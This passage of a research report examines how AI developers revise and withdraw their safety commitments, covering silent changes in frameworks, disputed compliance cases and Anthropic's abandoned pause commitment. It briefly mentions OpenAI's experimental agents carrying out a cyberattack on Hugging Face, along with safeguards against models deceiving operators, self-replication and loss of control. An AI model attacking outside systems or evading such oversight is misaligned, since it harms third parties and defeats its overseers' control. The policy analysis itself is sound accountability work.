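Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision. A change counted as announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For example, Meta wrote in its list of changes that its measure for high-risk models went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." A change counted as partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it. Google DeepMind, for instance, once illustrated its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. The new version refers only to "historical rates", and the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened"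 its definitions.

OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. The next version of its safety plan left outside evaluation to the company's discretion, and the plan's twelve-item list of changes does not include this one.

If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, there are two silent revision rates:

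strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64 percent (252 changes), while the lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30 percent. The strict rate is more useful to someone who relies on one particular safeguard, because hearing that a company has "adjusted" its safeguards doesn't tell them whether theirs is now weaker. The lenient rate is fairer for judging whether a company left a change out altogether.

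| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakened, among existing commitments that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
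| Naver 2024 to 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | no account | no account | 65% |

The table doesn't reliably show which developer is most open. The numbers for each revision are small, and most of the differences could be due to chance. The table also leaves out the five Anthropic revisions with redlines, which by Zhu's definition contain no silent changes. xAI has no rate because it never explained any of its revisions, which is surely worse for readers than explaining them incompletely. If xAI's 88 changes counted as silent, the overall strict rate would rise from 64 to 71 percent.

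In the twelve revisions, the developer weakened, removed or moved 75 percent (230 of 306) of the existing commitments that changed. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, those 230 changes make up about 48 percent of all material changes, and the frameworks seem to have changed in content more than they weakened overall. These counts don't show which description is better, because a new promise to publish a report counts as much as a lost promise to stop training.

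Zhu counted about 540 commitments in the older versions. At the next revision, developers weakened, removed or moved 43 percent of them, strengthened about 14 percent and left the rest alone. Most of these revisions were large rewrites. In the one small Anthropic revision with a redline that Zhu traced as a check, 56 of 61 commitments survived unchanged. Still, a promise in today's framework may not survive the next large revision.

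Developers were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33 and 30 percent. Developers therefore mentioned the affected area about equally often in both cases, but they were less likely to make a weakening clear than a strengthening. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions, though some of those contained only two or four strengthenings. Zhu thinks the pattern resembles decoupling but does not infer intent, because the people who write these accounts may be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

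In its account of version 3.0, which is about 14,000 words long, Anthropic argues for loosening its promises but fails to identify 58 of the 86 material changes on the strict reading. A redline would have shown them all. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but not to list each commitment it altered. On the strict reading, the share of material changes left unidentified was 60 percent for the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made no difference, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

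### How far to trust the coding

One of Anthropic's Claude models helped code all 710 entries in the first round. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and a sample of 45 from the rest. The same model coded every entry again in three more runs, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any run disagreed with the existing code. Other instances of the model then coded those entries again without seeing the earlier decisions.

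Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on what kind of change it was (0.92 for both). Agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

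The re-examination lowered the strict rate from 67 to 64 percent and the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent. The strict rate and the share of weakenings therefore look fairly solid, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how a coder reads a vague sentence in a list of changes. Zhu was the only human coder, and had also written the rules and held the hypothesis. The only models used were Claude models, which may share the same mistakes and whose maker is one of the companies in the study. Zhu has released the texts and codes, so a sceptic can redo the work.

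### What companies could show they had done

Developers can weaken a promise without breaking it, and there is little evidence on whether they followed their frameworks while the promises were in force. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes this to the fact that most frameworks are new, companies publish little information and standardised external audits are lacking. The broadest evidence on conduct therefore comes from older and looser pledges.

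Wang and colleagues applied their 30 questions on the White House commitments to documents that the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers each answered every question for every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

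OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, with 13. All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks because they made no models that produce either. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

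The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft. The study gives the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another because it scores Palantir inconsistently. The table of scores gives Palantir full marks for weight security, but the text lists it among eleven companies with zero, which would make the average 17 percent. Depending on Palantir's score, ten or eleven of the sixteen companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the three questions on the subject.

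These companies may still have protected their weights. A company has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves, and some of the signatories barely develop models. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each satisfied two of the three questions from public documents, so a company can evidently disclose something useful without compromising its security.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for those that signed that September. Being a large, well-staffed developer seems to explain the scores at least as well as signing early does. Six of the first seven companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, and they averaged 74 percent. The seventh, Inflection, most of whose staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024, scored 37 percent, below the average for the later group. Wang and colleagues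 suspect a selection effect, in which the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments better. Without scores from before the companies signed, nobody can tell how much the pledge changed the companies' behavior.

A score built from public documents also depends on how much a company publishes. Suppose two companies have each done 24 of the 30 things. If one has documented 20 of them and the other 10, they score 67 and 33 percent for the same conduct. Companies with large communications teams will therefore tend to score well. This bias may also explain why the scores for conduct are so similar to the scores for framework quality.

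| Company | Framework text | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical order. Both sets of scores are based on what companies write about themselves, so the correlation may not mean that companies with better plans behave better.

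A few outside reports describe problems that such documents can omit. OpenAI got full marks for testing its models by attacking them. Yet Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeats a whistleblower's account, first given to The Washington Post, that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its staff. OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, but Transformer reported that its programme excluded problems with the models themselves. The company may have widened the programme before the scoring ended, or the scorers may have accepted less than its critics wanted.

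Companies can be reluctant to report even when reporting is part of the pledge. At a security conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord, which contained eight commitments on deceptive AI content, including one to be open with the public. A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the signatories' accounts of what they had done. When Senator Mark Warner wrote to them, 85 percent gave him some information. Fewer than half sent a progress report for the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center.

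The companies addressed on average about two thirds of the commitments in each report. Some replies were specific, such as Google's description of its 25 million euro contribution to a fact-checking fund. Others were little more than assurances, such as X's statement that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation. The Brennan Center had no means of checking the claims and took them all at face value, so its review measures how willing companies were to account for their promises more than how well they kept them. That willingness seems to depend on who is asking, since a senator who can call executives to a hearing got roughly twice the response that a policy institute did.

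### Promises that critics say companies missed

Averages don't show the cases in which a company had made a definite promise and had a reason to break it. Four such cases have attracted particular attention. In each, the company disputes that it broke its promise or has since done part of what it promised.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people, spread over four years. Sutskever and Leike led the team responsible for this work until May 2024. That month Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team's share had stayed far below 20 percent. In August Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across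 the entire company.

Altman presented this as the promise OpenAI had already made, but it covers different work. Safety efforts across a company can include the filters and abuse monitoring that any commercial product needs. The original four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI has loosened the promise but has not missed it. According to Fortune, OpenAI was well behind schedule after ten months, which was a bad sign in the study of emissions targets. The original promise has also become easier to keep, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company now has ten times as much, the promised amount is 2 percent of the total.

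In the White House commitments, Google promised to publish reports on significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without one, and within days anyone could use the model for free. Google said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model was generally available. It published a short model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) on April 16 and a fuller one later that month. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it had honoured them.

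Neither pledge set a number of days, so Google can argue that it kept its word. A single delay of a few weeks is a small lapse. But the company's defence would excuse much longer delays, because Google decides which releases to call experimental, and that label doesn't change the risks to the public.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied to critics that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company did not publish the results at the time. It published a model card on August 20, about six weeks after the release. The framework in force in July was still a draft, which is a partial excuse, though xAI had by then had the draft out for five months.

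The same day, xAI replaced the draft with a final version. According to Stelling and colleagues, the draft had contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyberattack tests, and the final version left them out. Companies have good reasons to drop badly chosen thresholds, but dropping them just after a model has exceeded them, without publishing an explanation, is what one would expect from a developer that keeps thresholds only until a model reaches them. This is stronger evidence against xAI than the late model card, although many outsiders noticed only the model card.

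The case with the most legal weight concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classed as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating triggered extra safeguards against a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, the company had broken SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber risk with an ability to act independently over long periods, and that its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

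OpenAI conceded that its framework was ambiguously worded, and it used the safety report released with the model to explain what it had meant. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear. OpenAI also told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement.

OpenAI's reading may be right, and the poor wording may have been an honest mistake. But the timing counts against OpenAI, because it could have clarified the sentence before the release and instead announced its interpretation when its ability to ship already depended on it. This is weak evidence that OpenAI would knowingly break a clear promise, but better evidence that it will interpret unclear promises, which are common in most frameworks, in favour of release.

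The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or fine over the model has become public. In September 2026 the Midas Project made a simpler accusation, about a second document that OpenAI had published that May to meet its legal duties. This document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) found no such tiers in the reports on the next three releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

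OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, this older framework includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally and left them out of its reports. It is odd that it hadn't published them after three releases, since doing so would largely answer the charge.

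The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern of companies failing to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases fit that description, but a group that looks for violations will mostly find violations. Nobody has counted how often companies kept a commitment that conflicted with a release, so the cases can't show how often they break them. The cases also can't be used to rank developers, because OpenAI has published more promises than most and more people are checking them.

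California eventually sued OpenAI over a different matter, how the company develops and tests its models. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced the lawsuit on November 15. The suit follows a July cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. The state has yet to prove these allegations. The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. A company that breaks its safety promises may therefore face legal trouble even where its framework is too vague to enforce.

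## Commitments withdrawn or loosened before they came due

A developer that expects to break a safety promise can often withdraw it first. The best-documented example is Anthropic's commitment to pause, which lasted from September 2023 to February 2026. The company has published every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so outsiders can see what it changed and when.

### Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

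The original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for models that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Its central promise, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The only exception was for an extreme emergency.

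In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover rivals without equivalent safeguards, if their conduct posed a serious risk to the world and Anthropic would add little to that risk. If Anthropic used the exception, it would have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists eleven "most notable" changes from that revision, and the wider exception is not among them. Anthropic wrote in the same entry that it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

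The company loosened other promises in the same revision. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, such a model would trigger only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that this ability did not by itself call for ASL-3. The 2023 policy also called for tests with a sixfold safety margin, to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one field to show that margin, and it replaced the figure with a requirement for rough estimates.

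Anthropic made two more changes in the spring of 2025, shortly before it first had to apply ASL-3. In one, on March 31, it dropped its promise to define its tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't fall naturally into levels. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had earlier cited this promise to a critic as a reason to believe that the policy would set firm conditions for halting.

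On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers from whom ASL-3 security had to protect a model's weights. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the danger at this level came from many amateurs getting dangerous help from a model, that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is a fair argument, although an insider who stole the weights and published them would give every amateur a copy with no filters. The timing is harder to defend, because the company had more than a year and a half to say the original standard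 was too strict and did so just before it had to comply. A scorer should record the original security promise as loosened and the revised one as kept.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks acceptable. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy and removed that sentence.

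| Subject | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in two competitive situations |
| Security against state-backed thieves | Expected at higher capability levels | Recommended for the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Maintain or improve, whatever rivals do |
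| Radiological and nuclear risks | Covered | No longer covered |
| Report on overall risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | Every three to six months, including some unreleased models |
| Public safety goals | No equivalent | A published roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic would then delay until its own protections were as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one careless rival is close behind, so the remaining promises cover the cases in which a delay would set Anthropic back the least against its competitors.

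Williams and Freund say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. It now begins with modest safeguards and raises them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises to make a significant effort to match any better protection that a competitor introduces at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay a model to do so.

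If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals would impose the risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now both approve the report justifying the decision. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted information readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic itself decides whether these conditions are met.

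Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it had found its thresholds too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the higher levels might require security that no company could achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible".

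Anthropic mainly argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". It also wrote that its previous policy had required it to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This description is hard to reconcile with the escape clause the policy had included since 2024, and it supports people who had read the pause commitment as unconditional.

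### What happened when the threshold arrived

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, publishing a marked-up copy each time. These revisions loosened some parts of the policy and tightened others. According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still current on December 2.

In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it redefined its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model must now be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, a higher bar than significantly helping a skilled team. But the weapon now need only threaten harm comparable to COVID-19, rather than harm far beyond it. In July the company restricted the fully unredacted risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance had been entitled to read, to a group of at least 200 employees,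 citing its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

The most important edits concern AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not researchers' productivity. In its example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the threshold isn't met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady. It also includes an alternative test of whether models could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times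 the cost.

On November 10, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), based this decision on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR, an outside reviewer, had already suggested on November 5 that the company was late. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

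So the withdrawn promise might have come due less than nine months after Anthropic withdrew it. Williams and Freund note that the research threshold in version 3.0 was how Anthropic had previously defined the highest of its levels for automated AI research. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has written that people at Anthropic generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that level. Under the old policy, the company might now have had to choose between achieving that security, pausing, and invoking its escape clause. (The match is imperfect, because Anthropic has since redefined the threshold and based its November decision partly on models that don't exist yet.)

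On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and its control over the model's behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presented this and other steps as voluntary. He still thought that stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

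The delay is evidence that Anthropic would still sometimes hold back under the rewritten policy. But it is much less than the old policy promised, because the company decides how long the delay lasts and how much progress is enough.

### What the old policy achieved

A promise may change a developer's behavior even if the developer can revise it. The best evidence is the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic activated in May 2025. They include classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic also added access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to copy a large file of model weights unnoticed.

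Anthropic did this without being sure that it had to. It could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could seriously help an amateur make a weapon, but it hadn't established that the model could. An unreliable developer could easily have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait for better evidence. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

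Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy, believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong filters without it. He says filters have to work in every product and on the platforms of other companies that sell Claude. They sometimes block harmless questions, so customers complain and ask for exemptions. Many teams had to do extra work that wasn't their own priority, and he says a written requirement settled arguments that would otherwise have dragged on. He is less impressed by the policy's effect on security, where he thinks it encouraged useful hiring but also caused confusion about what the standard required.

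This testimony comes from an insider who was defending the policy's replacement, so he had some reason to describe the old policy's faults but little reason to exaggerate its successes. It is still hard to know what Anthropic would have done with no policy. Anthropic reports that some other companies have since built similar filters. Its example may have influenced them, as the company believes, or the growing abilities of the models might have pushed every leading developer to build them anyway.

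Karnofsky concludes that a written target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's ASL-3 filters fit that description, and staff had a reason to work towards them. The requirement for security against the most capable states did not fit it, and he thinks it mainly gave people a reason to argue that Anthropic hadn't reached the relevant threshold. If he is right, an outsider should expect Anthropic to make real sacrifices to keep promises that are achievable, and to rewrite the others before they come due.

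### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite is that everyone should have expected it. He helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and he says that a long voluntary pause was never one of the main aims. He wanted the policies to push companies into doing safety work, to try out rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. A first attempt at a completely new kind of policy was bound to change a great deal, in his view, and people should judge each change by whether it makes the world safer. (He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and so has a large stake in the company's success.)

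The early documents partly support Karnofsky. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested that companies might include an escape clause in case reckless rivals were pulling ahead. But METR also wanted any company that used the clause to say openly that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this required more certainty about the risks than anyone has.

Karnofsky also wrote that he didn't believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so admitting it would do little harm. On his view, Anthropic's next promise would show outsiders what the company now plans, and the company would have some reason to keep it to avoid embarrassment. Whether the company kept it would then depend mostly on whether its leaders still agreed with it when it came due. Judging each revision on its merits is a reasonable way to write policy,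 but it doesn't help people who planned around the old version, and the company that judges the revisions also benefits from looser terms.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish, says that Anthropic employees described the policy to him very differently, telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company. Some said that Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Most of this happened in private, but Mowshowitz reprints a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy.

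After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words can be read that way, but the critic wanted to know whether Anthropic would pause, and a reader would have taken the answer to be yes. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the policy bound the company, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He has asked for more detail about who made important decisions because of that impression. Several people say that they or others did, but few have described a particular decision, so it is unclear how much people relied on it.

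Mowshowitz connects the episode to an earlier belief, also widespread, that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. He argues that both times, people worried about AI were friendlier to the company because of an impression it did not correct. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the promise. But he concludes that outsiders should now treat the company's commitments as statements of intent, and he has more hope for a stand a company takes today than for one it says it will take later.

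Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that pausing only because of an ill-judged promise would have been strange. But he wants the company to face consequences for having made the promise. Nearly all of the participants therefore agree that Anthropic would not have kept its word, and perhaps should not have, but they disagree about whether withdrawing it should count against the company.

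On that point Habryka has the better argument, at least for anyone who wants future promises to be informative. If outsiders accept every withdrawal that comes with a good explanation, an unreliable developer can promise anything and explain later. Critics who remember the old promise impose a penalty that the policy itself lacked. So far, the penalty seems to be mainly that Anthropic has lost standing with people who work on AI safety. It didn't stop the company from selling shares to the public in November 2026.

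Williams and Freund come closest to defending the withdrawal as a sign of honesty. They say Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, which would give it a reason to play down the risk its own models added. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone, explain why, and offer more openness in exchange. They prefer the third, although they were unhappy with the change at first and still think it makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely.

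Their argument gives outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic when it says what it will not do. A patient but unreliable developer would have left the pause commitment in place for as long as it attracted recruits and goodwill, and Anthropic gave up some of both by withdrawing it early. But candour is worth most when it is prompt, and nobody outside the company knows how long its leaders had doubted the promise before they withdrew it. In May 2025, Anthropic was still repeating its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards.

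Anthropic's record on the new promises is good so far, but short. It published a risk report with version 3.0 of its policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, has a section on policy changes. By April Anthropic had met two goals on its roadmap, one of which was to launch research into much stronger security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company finished an automated system for attacking its own filters almost three months early, though it had started with only moderate confidence that it could. Anthropic graded itself on all of this, and none of it required giving up a product, so it is only slight evidence of what the company would do if keeping a promise meant losing its lead.

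Mowshowitz has offered a better test. He expected Anthropic to release its models more or less regardless of the risk, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. It isn't clear whether the November 2026 delay qualifies. Six weeks is short, and Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, writes that Anthropic has acknowledged a competitive cost, and the delay may last longer than six weeks.

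### Withdrawals at other companies

OpenAI loosened its safety framework ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In the April 2025 version, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

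These conditions are stricter in one respect than Anthropic's old clause, because OpenAI said it would act only after a rival had released a system, while Anthropic's clause also covered a rival that was about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. It added the clause about three months before it first treated one of its models as high risk for biological weapons, so the promise had become flexible by the time it required much of the company. This doesn't show that OpenAI planned it that way, since companies tend to reread their policies when they are about to have to follow them.

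Google DeepMind had taken a similar step in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. Meta's switch to deploying high-risk models with mitigations was the plainest of these changes, so readers who had relied on the old rule at least knew that Meta had dropped it.

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance was older than any safety framework. In 2018, thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. The principles listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On February 4, 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version without this list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, two senior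 executives, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI, but they did not explain why the list was removed.

Unlike a pause commitment, this promise applied continuously from the day Google made it. Google says it kept the promise for years, and it withdrew the promise when it no longer wanted to be bound. There is also better evidence that people relied on this promise. Employees had demanded it, and Time magazine reported in 2024 that about 200 people at Google DeepMind had signed a letter against military contracts that appealed to the company's principles. Within a year, Google removed the text on which they had based their argument.

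| Promise | Notice | Main reason given | Timing | Who had relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause commitment | Open, with a long explanation | Rivals would not match it | Under nine months before it said it had met a key threshold | Safety researchers and advocates, by their own account |
| Anthropic's security against insiders | Open, described as minor | Insiders added little to the risk | Eight days before the standard took effect | Little public evidence |
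| OpenAI's fixed limits on release | Open | A rival might release without safeguards | About three months before its first high-risk biological rating | Little public evidence |
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge | New text published, removal not explained | Democracies should lead in AI | Almost seven years after it took effect | Employees who had campaigned for it |

The loosening extends beyond these examples. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported in its AI Safety Index of July 2026 that four developers had weakened their pause commitments. The institute gathers evidence about each company and selects the experts who use it to grade the companies. It also organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so readers may suspect that the experts share its views, which is a good reason to be cautious about the grades.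 This matters less for the finding about pause commitments, because anyone can compare the old and new wording, though people may still disagree about whether a particular change weakens a commitment.

Williams and Freund worried in early 2026 that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to lower their own commitments without becoming more open in return. The index's finding is consistent with that worry but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their promises depend on what their rivals did about a year before Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, so at least some of the pressure to loosen commitments came from something other than Anthropic's rewrite.

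### What could have predicted these withdrawals

Cost best distinguishes the promises Anthropic kept from those it withdrew. Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place at reasonable cost, and it did. Karnofsky thought that achieving security that could withstand attacks by states in time would mean pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting Anthropic's products severely enough to have a similar effect. Anthropic turned that requirement into advice for the industry. Anthropic made both promises in the same policy and under the same board, so differences in the company's character can't explain why it kept only one. Cost also helped to predict which emissions targets companies met.

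An escape clause is a weaker guide to which promise a developer will drop, because Anthropic's clause covered all of its safeguards, including the ones it kept. Broadening the clause is more informative. In October 2024, sixteen months before it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic broadened its exception from an extreme emergency to ordinary competition. Anyone who noticed would have learned that the company was already thinking about proceeding if its rivals did. Few people seem to have drawn that conclusion, perhaps because the company left the broader exception out of its list of changes.

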